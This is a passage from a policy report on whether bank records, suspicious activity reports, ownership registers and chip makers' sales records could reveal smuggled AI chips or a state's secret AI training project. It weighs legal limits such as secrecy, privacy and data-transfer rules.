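Almost half of the $413 million went to possible technology buyers in Oman, and another quarter to companies in Hong Kong. One Omani company received about $30 million from two Hong Kong shell companies in the first three months of 2024. FinCEN found that 87% of the technology buyers' money came from likely shell companies, while the buyers paid almost only electronics and technology firms. Analysts could therefore identify these buyers by who paid them and whom they paid, without an invoice naming the goods. The same search might find a trading company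 that receives money from new shell companies and passes it to server resellers.

Such a search would produce false alarms, as the earlier calculation showed. FinCEN warns that its signs of a shell company, such as recent registration, a shared address and little online presence, also occur in other kinds of illegal activity. FinCEN could check these signs against companies already under sanctions for links with Iran, but investigators looking for AI chips have fewer known fronts to compare with.

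FinCEN calls many of the links only "potential", and the data cover only activity that somebody noticed and reported. A suspicious activity report (SAR) can also include lawful or attempted payments. The $9 billion is therefore neither a proven total nor an estimate of everything Iran moved.

The analysis also came late, in October 2025, between 10 and 21 months after the payments. Banks had reported some of the payments much earlier, but it is hard to tell how many they recognised as suspicious without government help. The Treasury added several of the companies to its sanctions list after the payments, and FinCEN sent banks an advisory about Iranian networks in June 2025. A suspicious activity report filed in July 2025 could therefore describe a payment from January 2024 that the bank reconsidered only because of this new information. Whatever prompted the reports, the $9 billion had passed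 through correspondent accounts at American banks.

### How often do banks find the buyers themselves?

No published figure seems to exist for the share of procurement cases that banks find without a government tip. FATF reports that many countries rely heavily on suspicious transaction reports to detect proliferation financing, but nearly a third did not mention using them for this. One likely reason is that many countries have not made proliferation financing a crime, so their banks have less reason to report it.

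Four cases that FATF and American prosecutors describe show how government information and bank records come together.

| Case | First known lead | What the financial records added |
|---|---|---|
| LIMMT, missile materials for Iran | The American government had already imposed sanctions | Aliases, evidence for the charges and later a seizure |
| Canadian company, controlled integrated circuits | The police told the financial intelligence unit in 2017 | New suspects and support for charges abroad |
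| Two French companies, American electronics for Russia | The financial intelligence unit asked banks to watch a particular person and his companies | Further reports from banks, and frozen assets |
| Company in the United Arab Emirates, electrical inverters | Licensing officials noticed contradictory papers | Three frozen accounts with about $9,500 |

The Canadian case is the most similar to chip smuggling. One report on the company described shell companies in tax havens and transfers from countries that did not match the senders' addresses. These features would have looked suspicious even to a bank that knew nothing about integrated circuits. The suspicion that the company was shipping controlled circuits came from the police. The financial intelligence unit then gave them information that led them to people they had not known about, and they told the unit that this had triggered a new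 investigation.

In the French case, the banks filed their reports after the authorities had asked them to look for a named person, so they were following up a government lead, although FATF presents the case as an example of bank reports starting an investigation. In the Emirati case, the supposed seller of the inverters traded mainly in nuts. A bank might have noticed this mismatch, but the shipment was worth only about $25,000.

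Governments chose which cases to give FATF and may prefer those in which several agencies worked together, so the four cases can't show how often banks act alone. But FATF concludes that banks may struggle to detect complex schemes through their standard checks unless governments share information with them. Companies also told FATF that they received little feedback on their reports.

Earlier research reached similar conclusions. RUSI called the efforts of governments and financial institutions "highly uneven" in 2016. King's College London's *Study of Typologies of Financing of WMD Proliferation* (2017), a collection of cases, found that efforts to disrupt proliferation through its financing are most likely to succeed when governments and the private sector cooperate.

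Nobody knows how many networks all these methods miss. Jacobson cites a German prosecutor who said in the late 2000s that investigators had uncovered only "the tip of the iceberg" of Iran's nuclear black market. Germany devoted far more people to these cases than Italy, which was one of Iran's main European trading partners but had only eight investigators in its export-control office.

### Would AI chips be easier or harder to trace?

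AI chip purchases are easier to monitor because they tend to involve larger payments. Li's dollar transactions averaged about $52,000, so the $500,000 minimum in FinCEN's Iranian analysis would have excluded a typical one, but it would have included a payment for two H100 servers, which cost about $600,000. Lui's alleged shipments of AI servers were worth almost three-quarters as much as all the payments that FinCEN linked to possible Iranian technology buyers in 2024. A monitor can therefore ignore small payments and still see most of a large chip purchase, unless the buyer splits it into very small orders.

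The small number of chip makers also helps. Li could buy graphite, tungsten and steel from many producers, and no single company knew about all his orders. Nearly all the chips in the American smuggling cases came from Nvidia, which can compare orders from different resellers and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

The lawful market for AI chips makes covert purchases harder to identify. A bank that learned its customer was sending missile-grade aluminium to Iran would hardly need to know more, but an order for H100s looks like many thousands of others. The bank still has to find out where the chips will go, who owns the buyer and whether the seller has a licence.

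According to the American government's contribution to FATF's report, banks have filed more suspicious activity reports with the key term for Russia and Belarus than with FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, the term that would cover most chip smuggling. It says this is mainly because the restrictions on Russia and Belarus are broader, so banks can more easily recognise payments that may be connected with them. A bank can often see a link to Russia in the payment message, but an offence involving AI chips usually depends on facts that the message leaves out. Licence requirements for whole countries, like the new one for Malaysia, help banks but affect many more honest buyers.

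Pressure on banks can push payments into other channels. FATF reports that the number of countries hosting North Korean bankers fell from 14 in 2016 to four, partly because host governments enforced sanctions. Yet bankers in two of those four handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars between 2023 and mid-2024, and North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025. A chip buyer has fewer alternatives, because an established server maker is unlikely to accept $50 million in cryptocurrency from a stranger. Someone involved in the purchase will probably need a bank account, though it may belong to a reseller several steps from the real buyer.

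The greatest difference may be how much time investigators have. Weapons programmes buy parts for decades, so investigators who discover a front company two years late can still disrupt its next orders. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If analysts needed 10 to 21 months to trace the payments, as FinCEN did for Iran, they might still lead inspectors to the chips, but only after the model had been trained.

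## Which laws limit the monitoring?

Buying AI chips and training models on them are legal in most of the world. Banks must report a payment only when they have a reason for suspicion, so a bank need not report an established cloud company's $50 million payment for servers if nothing else about it is suspicious. When a bank does file a report, secrecy and privacy rules restrict who may use it.

### When an American bank must report

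The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American financial institutions to keep records and report certain transactions to the government. Under FinCEN's rule for banks, reproduced in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 that is relevant to a possible violation of the law if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that:

- the money comes from a crime, or somebody is disguising money as part of a plan to break federal law;
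- somebody designed the transaction to evade the Act's own requirements; or
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort that this customer would normally make, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The 2023 notice from FinCEN and BIS adds criminal use of a bank as a ground for reporting suspicious activity. FinCEN's rule for banks does not include this ground, but the federal banking regulators' rules include a similar one.

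The ground covering unusual transactions is the most useful for detecting covert purchases of AI chips. If a furniture importer orders 200 AI servers and cannot explain why, its bank may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), even if the bank does not know what offence the importer might be planning. But a bank has no reason to report a company on this ground if it builds data centres openly, even if its next model might be dangerous.

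A bank may also report a suspicious transaction when the rule does not require it to, and the law protects it from being sued for doing so. The bank must still believe that the transaction is relevant to a possible violation, so voluntary reporting helps with doubtful cases but would not let banks send FinCEN a list of everyone who buys chips.

The Act places no general duty to file SARs on chip makers, server resellers or cloud providers. These businesses must report receiving more than $10,000 in cash, and FinCEN and BIS ask them to use the export-evasion key term if such a payment looks suspicious, but hardly anyone buys servers with cash. Investment advisers, who run private funds that could finance a hidden project, will not have to file SARs until 1 January 2028, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Final Rule to Postpone Effective Date of Investment Adviser Rule*.

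### Does an export offence support a money-laundering charge?

Some of the strongest powers to search and share bank records apply only to suspected money laundering or terrorism. Investigators can use them in a chip case only if an export offence can be the crime underlying a laundering charge.

In the United States, an illegal chip export can usually serve as the underlying offence for a money-laundering charge. Section 1956 of title 18 of the U.S. Code lists the offences that qualify. In January 2025 the list included smuggling goods out of the country and violating the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions. It also included violations of the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress has repealed, but not of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS now controls chips. Prosecutors can avoid this gap by charging smuggling,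 as they did in Lui's case, because smuggling covers knowingly exporting goods in breach of any American law or regulation.

Laundering normally involves the proceeds of a crime, but the statute also covers some payments made with lawfully earned money. Section 1956 forbids sending money into or out of the United States with the intent to promote a listed offence. If a Malaysian company sends $5 million to California to buy servers for smuggling to China, the transfer can be an offence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of twice the sum. This provision does not apply if the buyer pays the same $5 million in lawfully earned money from an American account.

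Section 1956 can also apply when somebody breaks another country's export controls, provided that the chips are subject to American controls too and part of the payment takes place in the United States. For example, a dollar payment through New York for chips that left Malaysia without the required re-export permit could support an American laundering case.

European law is narrower than American law. A 2018 directive that binds most European Union members treats almost any offence with a maximum sentence of more than a year as a possible source of laundered money. Germany, for example, punishes unlicensed exports of listed dual-use goods with up to five years in prison, so a smuggler's earnings from them could be criminal proceeds there. But the conduct must be criminal under European or national law, so a breach of American re-export rules alone would not be enough. The directive also defines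 laundering as dealing with property derived from crime, so it has no close equivalent to the American offence of sending legally obtained money abroad to promote a crime.

Singapore requires anyone who learns in the course of business that property may be connected with a serious crime to report it. This includes property intended for use in such a crime, so even legally obtained money can trigger a report. A foreign offence counts only if the same conduct would have been a serious offence in Singapore, and the government has said that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. This helps explain why prosecutors in the Aperia case relied on alleged lies to suppliers, since fraud is a crime in Singapore whether or not the servers needed an American licence.

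### What a treaty would change

Each member of a treaty would have to make unlicensed AI training a crime under its own law to give banks a new crime to report. Countries that use a list of underlying offences would also have to add it to that list.

Section 1956, the American money-laundering statute, already covers foreign offences that a multilateral treaty obliges the United States to prosecute or extradite for, provided the transaction takes place at least partly in the country. If an AI treaty imposed that obligation and Japan made unlicensed training a crime, American prosecutors could pursue someone who moved the proceeds of a Japanese offence through New York. Unlicensed training in the United States would still be legal until Congress banned it.

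Clean money would remain a problem. A start-up might use its investors' money to buy American chips for an illegal run. Before the run, there are no criminal proceeds, and none of the money has to cross a border. Legislators could make it a crime to provide money knowing that it will fund such a run, as they did for terrorism. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the payer knew, which is difficult when the same chips could serve a permitted project.

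A licensing system would make the bank's work easier, because when it recognised a large purchase of AI servers, it could ask whether the buyer had registered the cluster. Nobody has to register one today. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would begin at sixteen H100s, or roughly $600,000 worth of servers.

| Purchase | American bank's position today | If unlicensed training were a crime |
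|---|---|---|
| An established cloud company buys 5,000 chips | Nothing to report | Nothing to report if the project is registered |
| A furniture importer buys 200 servers and gives no explanation | Probably has to report an unusual transaction | Same, and the bank can also ask for a licence |
| A start-up buys chips for an openly announced run above the treaty limit | Nothing to report | Would have a crime to suspect |
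| A trading company buys servers that it seems likely to smuggle to China | Has to report | Has to report |

Only the start-up's purchase changes from lawful to suspicious. A treaty would therefore add most to financial monitoring when the buyer hides neither its identity nor where its chips are going. If a buyer hides both, banks would still depend on the existing red flags.

### What investigators can obtain

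Americans have little constitutional protection for their bank records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in records that belong to the bank. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Under the Act, federal agencies generally need the customer's consent, a subpoena, a warrant or a formal request to obtain the records, and usually have to notify the customer.

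The 1978 Act protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people, but not companies. Janford Realtor could not have used it to block a request for its records, although its owners might have used it to protect the records of their personal accounts. Investigators still need a legal basis, such as a subpoena, to demand a company's records, and they have to know which bank to ask.

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, helps them find the bank. It works as follows:

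1. An investigating agency gives FinCEN the names of people or companies that it reasonably suspects of money laundering or terrorism, based on credible evidence.
2. FinCEN sends the names to thousands of financial institutions.
3. Each institution searches for accounts from the past 12 months and certain other transactions from the past six, normally within two weeks.
4. It tells FinCEN only whether it found a match.
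5. The agency obtains the actual records with a subpoena or other legal order.

Section 314(a) would be useful after customs officers had found a suspicious exporter, because one request could locate accounts that the company had never disclosed. But the agency has to supply the name, so it cannot ask every bank for new customers that buy GPUs. Banks also don't have to report every company that a named person owns, so a request that names only Ho might find his accounts but miss Janford's.

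### Sharing between banks and the secrecy of SARs

Section 314(b) protects registered American institutions from liability when they share information with each other under its rules. This could partly solve the problem in the earlier example of the $5 million server order. The New York correspondent could ask the California seller's bank what its customer sells, and the California bank could ask the correspondent whether the Malaysian buyer had paid other American resellers. By combining this information, they might recognise an order for AI servers that neither could identify alone.

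Participation is voluntary, and the bank in Malaysia could not join. The American banks might therefore learn exactly what the buyer ordered but not who controls the buyer.

Banks cannot use section 314(b) to exchange suspicious activity reports (SARs) themselves. Federal regulations prohibit a bank and its employees from revealing that a SAR exists. If a private litigant subpoenas one, the bank must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN. Officials may disclose a SAR only when their duties require it, and those duties do not include answering requests in private lawsuits.

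The facts underlying a SAR are less secret than the SAR itself. Two banks may exchange payment records to prepare a joint SAR, provided that nobody involved in the transaction learns of the report. A bank may also give a SAR to a federal law enforcement agency. BIS describes itself as one, so the rule appears to let banks send it SARs directly, although Crowell & Moring advises that they cannot. A cautious bank can file the SAR with FinCEN and send BIS only the underlying facts.

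Keeping bank reports secret stops a suspect from moving the money or the servers, and it protects customers whose bank wrongly suspected them. It also makes the system harder to improve. Nvidia cannot learn that five banks have reported one of its customers, and an honest trading company may never learn that it lost its account because its bank misunderstood a shipment.

### European data protection

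The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows banks to process personal data when the law requires it, so it does not prevent them from checking customers or reporting suspicions. A company's name and account balance are not normally personal data, but the records behind a chip purchase also name directors, owners and employees, whose data the GDPR protects.

A bank that collected a director's details to prevent money laundering cannot freely reuse them for an unrelated purpose. If the EU wanted banks to look for unlicensed AI training, it would have to create a legal basis for the search and show that the amount of data was proportionate to the danger. Requiring banks to examine purchases above $500,000 by companies with no data centre would be easier to defend than requiring them to copy every customer's payments to a central database.

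The GDPR also restricts sending the data abroad. An order from a foreign court or agency to transfer data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. There are exceptions, including one for important public interests recognised in EU or national law, but they suit individual requests better than a continuous flow of payment data.

Courts can block even an international agreement to share data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that a draft deal to send airline passenger data to Canada was incompatible with fundamental rights, partly because it let authorities keep data on travellers who had left Canada, even without evidence against them. An AI agreement that involved collecting data on every chip buyer would probably face a similar challenge.

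### Why the SWIFT agreement cannot simply be reused

After September 2001 the US Treasury secretly began obtaining payment messages from SWIFT, a Belgian company. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT later moved its European messages out of its American data centre, so the United States needed an agreement with the EU to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected the first version in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. A revised agreement took effect that August.

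At first sight it seems ideal for tracing chip purchases, because it gives American analysts access to cross-border payment messages from many banks at once. Its terms rule this out:

| Term of the agreement | Consequence for AI chips |
|---|---|
| The Treasury may use the data only against terrorism and its financing | Chip smuggling and unlicensed training do not qualify |
| Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each request is necessary and narrow | It would have to reject a request made for export enforcement |
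| Each search needs existing evidence that its subject is connected with terrorism | Analysts cannot begin with an unknown buyer |
| Data mining and automated profiling are forbidden | Analysts cannot search for a suspicious pattern of payments |
| The Treasury must delete unused data within five years | Old payments may no longer be available |

Replacing the word "terrorism" with "AI" in the agreement on European SWIFT data would not allow a pattern search like the one FinCEN used to find possible Iranian technology buyers, because such a search would be illegal even if the target were a terrorist group. A useful AI agreement would therefore have to remove some of the safeguards that won the Parliament's approval, or allow only searches for names that investigators already had.

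The European Parliament would also have to consent to a new agreement. In 2013, it voted to call for the suspension of the existing agreement after reports that American intelligence had gained access to SWIFT outside its terms. The European Commission kept the agreement in force, but the vote showed that parliamentary support could weaken quickly.

These limits still allow ordinary investigations. If a suspect's payments passed through an American bank, investigators could subpoena the bank's own copies of the payment messages without using the EU agreement.

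### Who owns an American front company?

ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor, Hao Global and Earthmade were all American companies. With a federal ownership register, investigators could have looked up such companies before they knew where the companies banked.

Congress ordered a national registry of companies' real owners in the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. The reporting requirement took effect in 2024. It covered nearly 33 million companies, which had filed about 15 million reports before the government changed course, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies and then exempted them. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent.

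Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their owners, but only the foreign ones. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) also announces that FinCEN will delete the information it already holds on Americans. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, they argue that the exemptions remove more than 99.9% of the companies Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion, due by February 2027, is unlawful. The states estimate that fewer than 30,000 companies still have to report, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*.

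Two county prosecutors filed a separate suit in November. The exemption stands for now, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records. If the states win, American companies may have to report again. FinCEN could recover any deleted records only if the companies refiled them.

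The states also point out that a foreign company can avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary. The subsidiary can then order servers without anyone having to tell FinCEN that its owner lives in Hong Kong. A chip seller is also less likely to question an American buyer, and the sale involves no export.

Without the register, to find out who owns a company, investigators must subpoena "bank after bank", as the county prosecutors put it, unless they already know of a payment that leads to the right bank. If they suspect money laundering, a section 314(a) request can shorten the search.

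The register would have helped only a little in the known smuggling cases. Investigators identified the owners of Janford and Hao Global, and there is no public sign that they used the register to do so. A correct entry for Janford would have named Ho and Li but not the people in China who sent the money. The register would have been more useful for the Colorado company that people at its supposed office had never heard of, although a smuggler who gives a false address may also name a false owner.

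In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened member states' registers of company owners to the general public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Newer EU rules give access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who investigate financial crime. Volunteers of the kind *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* describes might have to prove that monitoring AI is a legitimate interest.

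### Requests to other countries

Financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group, a network with more than 170 members. If a New York bank reports the Malaysian trading company, FinCEN can ask Malaysia's unit who owns the company and where its money came from. This is usually faster than a formal request for legal assistance, but FinCEN can use the answer only for the agreed purpose and needs the Malaysian unit's permission to pass it on. Prosecutors will generally need a formal request to obtain evidence for court.

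The network works less well when two countries disagree about what is illegal. Members should not refuse to cooperate merely because they define offences differently, but they can withhold permission to pass information on if its use would fall outside their rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. A member whose country does not restrict AI chips might withhold permission on this ground in an American export case.

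China is the largest gap. Its financial intelligence unit, part of the central bank, has long been outside the Egmont Group, whose members include Taiwan. Hong Kong has its own unit, which is a member. This matters because Hong Kong companies appear in several of the smuggling cases. The Hong Kong unit could trace money through local banks but would need Beijing's help to follow it into mainland accounts. It may also be reluctant to help other countries enforce their unilateral sanctions, since Hong Kong does not enforce them itself.

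A 2015 memorandum between FinCEN and its Chinese counterpart lets them share information without the Egmont Group, but China has little reason to help the United States enforce controls it opposes. Chinese law also forbids banks from giving foreign authorities evidence for criminal cases without government approval.

American investigators can go further and subpoena a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. Since 2021 they have been able to demand records from any of the bank's accounts worldwide in a criminal investigation. In 2019 an American appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records in a North Korean case. Prosecutors could try this in a large chip case, but it would be a poor basis for routine monitoring, because every request could become a diplomatic dispute and cutting off a major Chinese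 bank would disrupt much lawful trade.

If China joined a treaty, the Chinese government might answer questions about a company that breached it, even if the government continued to reject questions about American export controls.

### The withdrawn plan to record smaller transfers

On 6 November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the recordkeeping threshold for cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. The agencies said they wanted fresh comments before any new proposal because more than five years had passed and the cryptocurrency industry had changed, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026).

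Lowering the threshold from $3,000 to $250 would have added almost nothing to the monitoring of AI chips, even if buyers split their payments. To keep each payment on a $5 million order below $3,000, a buyer would have to send at least 1,667 payments, which would look far stranger than a single large payment. The rule also concerns records that banks keep and pass to one another, so banks would not have had to report every $250 transfer to FinCEN.

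The withdrawal matters more as a sign of how the government now regards broad data collection. In October FinCEN had already dropped two other proposals, including one from 2023 that would have required institutions to report transactions involving cryptocurrency mixers, services that obscure where money comes from. It cited a potential "chilling effect on legitimate activity" and a heavy reporting burden, according to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026), although it still believes criminals use mixers. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* interprets the decisions as a sign that the administration considers financial privacy a legitimate interest to weigh against the danger of crime.

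### Would wider monitoring be justified?

The Treasury could collect more information on chip purchases without waiting for one to look suspicious. The Bank Secrecy Act lets it issue renewable orders that require businesses in a particular area to report certain transactions for up to 180 days. Since 2016, the Treasury has used this power to make title insurers identify the people behind shell companies that buy expensive homes without a mortgage. A similar order could, for example, require banks or server resellers in Los Angeles to report AI-hardware purchases above $500,000 by recently founded companies. The Treasury would have to justify the order under the Act's purposes, which include detecting money laundering and protecting national security.

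Civil-liberties groups object to reports about people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. Coin Center, which campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, called the plan for a $250 threshold "warrantless financial surveillance". The objection is weaker for chip orders, because few private individuals spend $500,000 on AI servers. It would be stronger if the government lowered the threshold, kept the reports indefinitely or used them for unrelated investigations. Legislators could restrict how the reports are used and set a deadline for deleting them, as the EU did in the SWIFT agreement.

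The monitoring could also harm honest buyers. American controls focus on companies with Chinese owners or headquarters, so a bank might treat any Chinese name as a reason for suspicion. Closing an account is often cheaper than investigating it, and secrecy rules make the decision hard to challenge. It would help to require banks to consider evidence such as the delivery site and to let customers explain a purchase before closing their accounts, but this would not protect customers whose bank prefers to avoid the trade altogether.

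The Treasury argues against collecting ownership records mainly because of the cost. It expects the exemption for American companies to save billions of dollars a year and says that "indiscriminate collection" would not give investigators highly valuable information, according to CBS News. The county prosecutors reply that investigators cannot know in advance which companies will matter, so the records have to be collected beforehand.

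Both arguments are stronger for a register of 33 million companies than for chip purchases. If banks spent two hours checking and reporting each of the estimated 9,500 large chip payments a quarter, the work would occupy about 40 full-time employees across the banking system. Teaching banks to recognise the purchases would probably cost more initially than this ongoing work.

Banks could offset some of the cost of this monitoring by doing less elsewhere. On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule under which it would expect banks' anti-money-laundering programmes to devote more attention to higher risks and less to lower ones (Gibson Dunn, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*, 2026). A bank would still need a reason to treat AI chips as a higher risk. FinCEN's 2021 national priorities include proliferation financing, but most known chip smuggling falls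 outside that term.

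## Could payments expose a government's own secret AI project?

Subpoenas, bank reports and company registers help only if the government that controls them wants to find the buyer. An international agreement on AI would also have to deal with governments that break it themselves. Such a government can order its banks and its financial intelligence unit to stay silent. Other countries would then depend on records of cross-border payments or on chipmakers' records.

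### Who is hiding from whom?

| Violator | Who can read the payment records | What a foreign financial intelligence unit would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| A smuggler who buys American chips for China | American authorities, and foreign ones that cooperate | Dollar payments and front companies |
| A company that hides a training run from its own government | That government, through its banks, tax authority and courts | Little, unless the company buys or rents abroad |
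| A state that hides a project from other states | The state itself | Payments for imports, but almost nothing for purchases at home |

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses a slightly different list: covert state projects, established AI companies that generally obey the law, and academics or other researchers with few resources. Scher, who also helped write the MIRI report and the draft treaty discussed earlier, suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring.

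Salary payments are also useful evidence, because Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. If a dozen of them leave well-known laboratories and an obscure institute starts paying their salaries, the payroll could reveal a project before it orders any chips. A government investigating its own companies can read those payroll records, but a foreign government usually can't. Payroll may also become less useful as evidence, since Scher expects AI systems, which aren't paid, to take over much of the research.

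Some forbidden research would cost too little to find through payments. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic improvements used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements came from work that used less than eight H100s' worth of computing power, or around 10^21 FLOP. At the rental price used earlier, 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,900.

A state that imports its chips leaves much the same payment trail as a smuggler, but it can prepare a better cover story. It can give its front company a genuine government contract, a working data centre and several years of ordinary business. If a foreign bank asks questions, the state's own banks can confirm the story.

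### Buying at home

Suppose a defence ministry wants 30,000 AI chips and its country makes them. The purchase could work like this:

1. The ministry moves money from its budget to a research institute's account at a state-owned bank.
2. The institute pays a domestic chip maker in the national currency.
3. The two companies' banks settle the payment through the central bank.
4. The chip maker delivers the chips by road.

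No step requires a correspondent bank, a foreign seller or a customs declaration. If a bank employee reported the payment as suspicious, the report would go to a financial intelligence unit that answers to the same government. The amount would not attract attention either, because the $1.8 billion cluster in the earlier example costs less than 1% of the annual military spending of either the United States or China.

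China is the most important case because it has its own chip industry. Huawei sells AI chips, and Scher counts the Chinese manufacturer SMIC among the few companies that make cutting-edge chips. Since 2015, China has also had its own system for cross-border payments in renminbi, called CIPS. A Malaysian reseller that accepts renminbi can be paid without a New York bank, although banks that use CIPS may still send some instructions over SWIFT.

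Epoch AI attributes roughly 1.1 million chips to unnamed owners in China. If each performed like an H100, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need 32,000 of them, or less than 3%. Outsiders would need ownership records from inside China to notice that a secret project had taken them.

Foreign payments can still show something about a domestic chip industry, because chip factories buy machines and materials from abroad. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring these suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases, which could lead inspectors to a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that frontier chip factories are currently too large and complex to keep secret.

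A state could more easily take chips from a factory that everyone knows about. The factory's imports would look normal, so foreign suppliers' accounts would show roughly how many chips it could make but not who received them. The 2023 paper proposes that inspectors check declared factories for hidden rooms and watch what leaves through the gates.

### Why watch the sellers?

Few companies make AI chips, however many front companies a state creates to buy them. Outside China, monitors could therefore learn more from the accounts of a few sellers than from those of millions of possible buyers.

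Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for hidden data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the chips, while a state could divide a large cluster among many buildings. In their example, a state splits 100,000 H100s into 20 sites of 5,000, each needing about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if training across separate sites cost 30% more, a state could afford it.

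Splitting the chips among many buildings is a state's best way to hide them from satellites, but it doesn't make the purchase any smaller. At $22,900 each, 100,000 H100s cost about $2.3 billion whether they are in one building or twenty. This is the strongest argument for using sellers' records, because splitting up the chips doesn't hide them from the company that sold them.

Scher and Thiergart also note that more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to uses other than AI. Inspectors searching data centres would therefore enter many buildings without AI chips, including some that hold government secrets. Scher and Thiergart still want countries to monitor data-centre construction, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

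To use sales records this way, inspectors would calculate how many chips a country ought to have:

**expected stock = chips declared at the start + chips bought − chips exported − chips destroyed**

Suppose a country declares 500,000 chips when it joins the agreement. Over the next year, sellers report delivering 200,000 more, and the country exports none and destroys 20,000. It should then have 680,000. If inspectors find only 650,000, the missing 30,000 would be almost enough for the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Nuclear inspectors do similar accounting for uranium and plutonium.

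Payments provide a second check on the sellers. If a chip maker reports delivering 10,000 chips to a customer but has received enough money for 12,000, it has to explain the difference. Memory sales provide a third check. A B200 contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the 14,300 B200s needed for the same run contain 114,400 stacks. Since only three companies make this memory, inspectors could compare their sales with the number of finished chips. To hide the 14,300 chips, a chip maker would have to persuade a memory maker to falsify its records too, or claim that the memory was lost in production.

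### Matching the accounts to within one per cent

Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $89.0 billion. One per cent of that is $890 million, which is more than the cost of the H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would have to match the accounts to within less than 1 per cent to notice the purchase.

| Size of run | Price of the H100s | Share of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue |
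|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $7.4 million | 0.008% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $74 million | 0.08% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $735 million | 0.8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $7.4 billion | 8% |

Using B200s would reduce the share for a run of 10^26 FLOP to about 0.6%. A buyer could also spread the purchase of the H100s over two years, at about $92 million a quarter, or 0.1%.

Company accounts are not designed to match this closely. Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking equipment, and different customers pay different prices. Timing causes even larger errors, because Nvidia sold almost $1 billion of data-centre products a day in that quarter. Recording one day's deliveries late would shift more revenue between quarters than the whole secret purchase was worth. Comparing dollar totals could expose the purchase of chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but probably not for anything much smaller.

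Counting chips by serial number avoids the problems with prices and lets inspectors identify exactly which chips are missing. But the count has to be very accurate too. At $40,000 each, $89 billion would buy about 2.2 million B200s, and a count that missed 1% of them would miss 22,000, again more than the project needs.

Broken chips are a likely source of errors. If owners reported 1% of their new chips as scrapped and nobody checked, a state could claim that the chips for its secret cluster had failed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction.

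Existing chips are a bigger problem than new sales, because a state could use old chips it never declared even if every new chip were accounted for. Epoch counts 20.2 million existing chips and has not traced 22% of them to a named owner. One per cent of the total is 202,000 chips, enough for six clusters of 32,000 H100s.

### Would a classified programme appear in the sales records?

Under the draft treaty, investigators would collect several years of sales records from chip companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. National authorities would see the complete records, and international inspectors could check samples. Scher and colleagues expect these checks to give some assurance against secret state projects, because even classified programmes probably bought their chips through "traceable channels" at some point.

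Sales records could plausibly expose a government programme that began before an agreement. A government that bought Nvidia chips while this was legal had little reason to hide the purchase from Nvidia, and it can't easily change the company's records afterwards. Intelligence agencies do use cover names, but the seller would still know that it had supplied, say, 5,000 chips to somebody.

The words "at some point" make the claim much weaker. A sales record may lead from Nvidia to a server maker and a reseller, then stop. The draft treaty itself estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Nvidia sold each of these chips to someone, so each was traceable at first, but that original sale does not show who has the chip now.

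The claim is even weaker for Chinese chips. If the Chinese government ordered Huawei to leave a delivery out of its records, the company would have little choice but to comply. The national authorities who can see the complete records would be working for the violator, and foreign inspectors would have only their samples.

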